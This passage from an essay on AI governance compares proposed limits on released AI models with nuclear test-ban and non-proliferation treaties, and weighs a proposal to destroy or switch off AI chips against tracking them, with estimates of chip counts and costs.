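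Treaties on nuclear testing are a closer comparison. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads without removing any existing ones. The MIRI draft similarly limits the improvement of released models and leaves the existing ones alone. An exemption based on what inspectors can detect need not be permanent, since the two governments narrowed theirs after eleven years.

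The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted the weapons of the existing nuclear powers while trying to stop other countries from acquiring any. That bargain is harder to apply to open weights, because everyone who downloaded a model already has it. Scher also says AI is harder to control than most of the precedents because private companies own it, the same improvements make it more useful and more dangerous, and much more money is at stake. He compares the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion at the time, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion.

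Nuclear controls rely on restricting fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make, as well as on keeping bomb designs secret. For released models, the scarce physical ingredient is chips.

### Scrapping the chips instead

The most drastic way to reduce the capability available from released models would be to destroy the hardware that runs them. *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*, a blog post by an AI safety advocate, proposes getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back unregistered chips, perhaps at well above their price. The post argues that the world would then not have to choose between catastrophe and mass surveillance, because nobody would need to watch what people do with their computers.

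Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and decided against it. They concede that destroying them would give more warning, since a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. But they think governments can track chips and verify how people use them, and that the extra warning isn't clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

Released models strengthen the case for scrapping chips, because people can copy a surviving model file but not a surviving chip. If governments destroyed 99 percent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about 171,000 would remain, enough for some 10,700 clusters of 16. Destroying 99.9 percent would leave about 1,070 clusters, so very few people could use the largest models. A model with 14 billion weights would still run on a laptop, so scrapping AI chips would not remove the capabilities of models that small.

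At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 17.1 million would cost more than 500 billion dollars, although the same computing power costs less with newer chips. That figure excludes the factories, and the post is vague about which of them would close. One reader asked whether it meant shutting down TSMC entirely, which would be hard to reconcile with the post's assurance that people could keep their phones and laptops.

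The post concedes that the plan gets less effective with time, as people buy more chips and both open and closed models improve. Better algorithms would weaken it further by making each surviving chip more useful. The plan also needs most of the world to take part. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a ban on building data centres in one country wouldn't stop superintelligence from being developed. The group prefers a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country has to stop alone.

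Governments could also switch the chips off without destroying them, as the MIRI draft requires when inspectors can't verify their use. The largest released models would be just as hard to run while the chips stayed off, and governments could restore services later. But a country that left the treaty could turn its chips back on and would not need ten years to rebuild.
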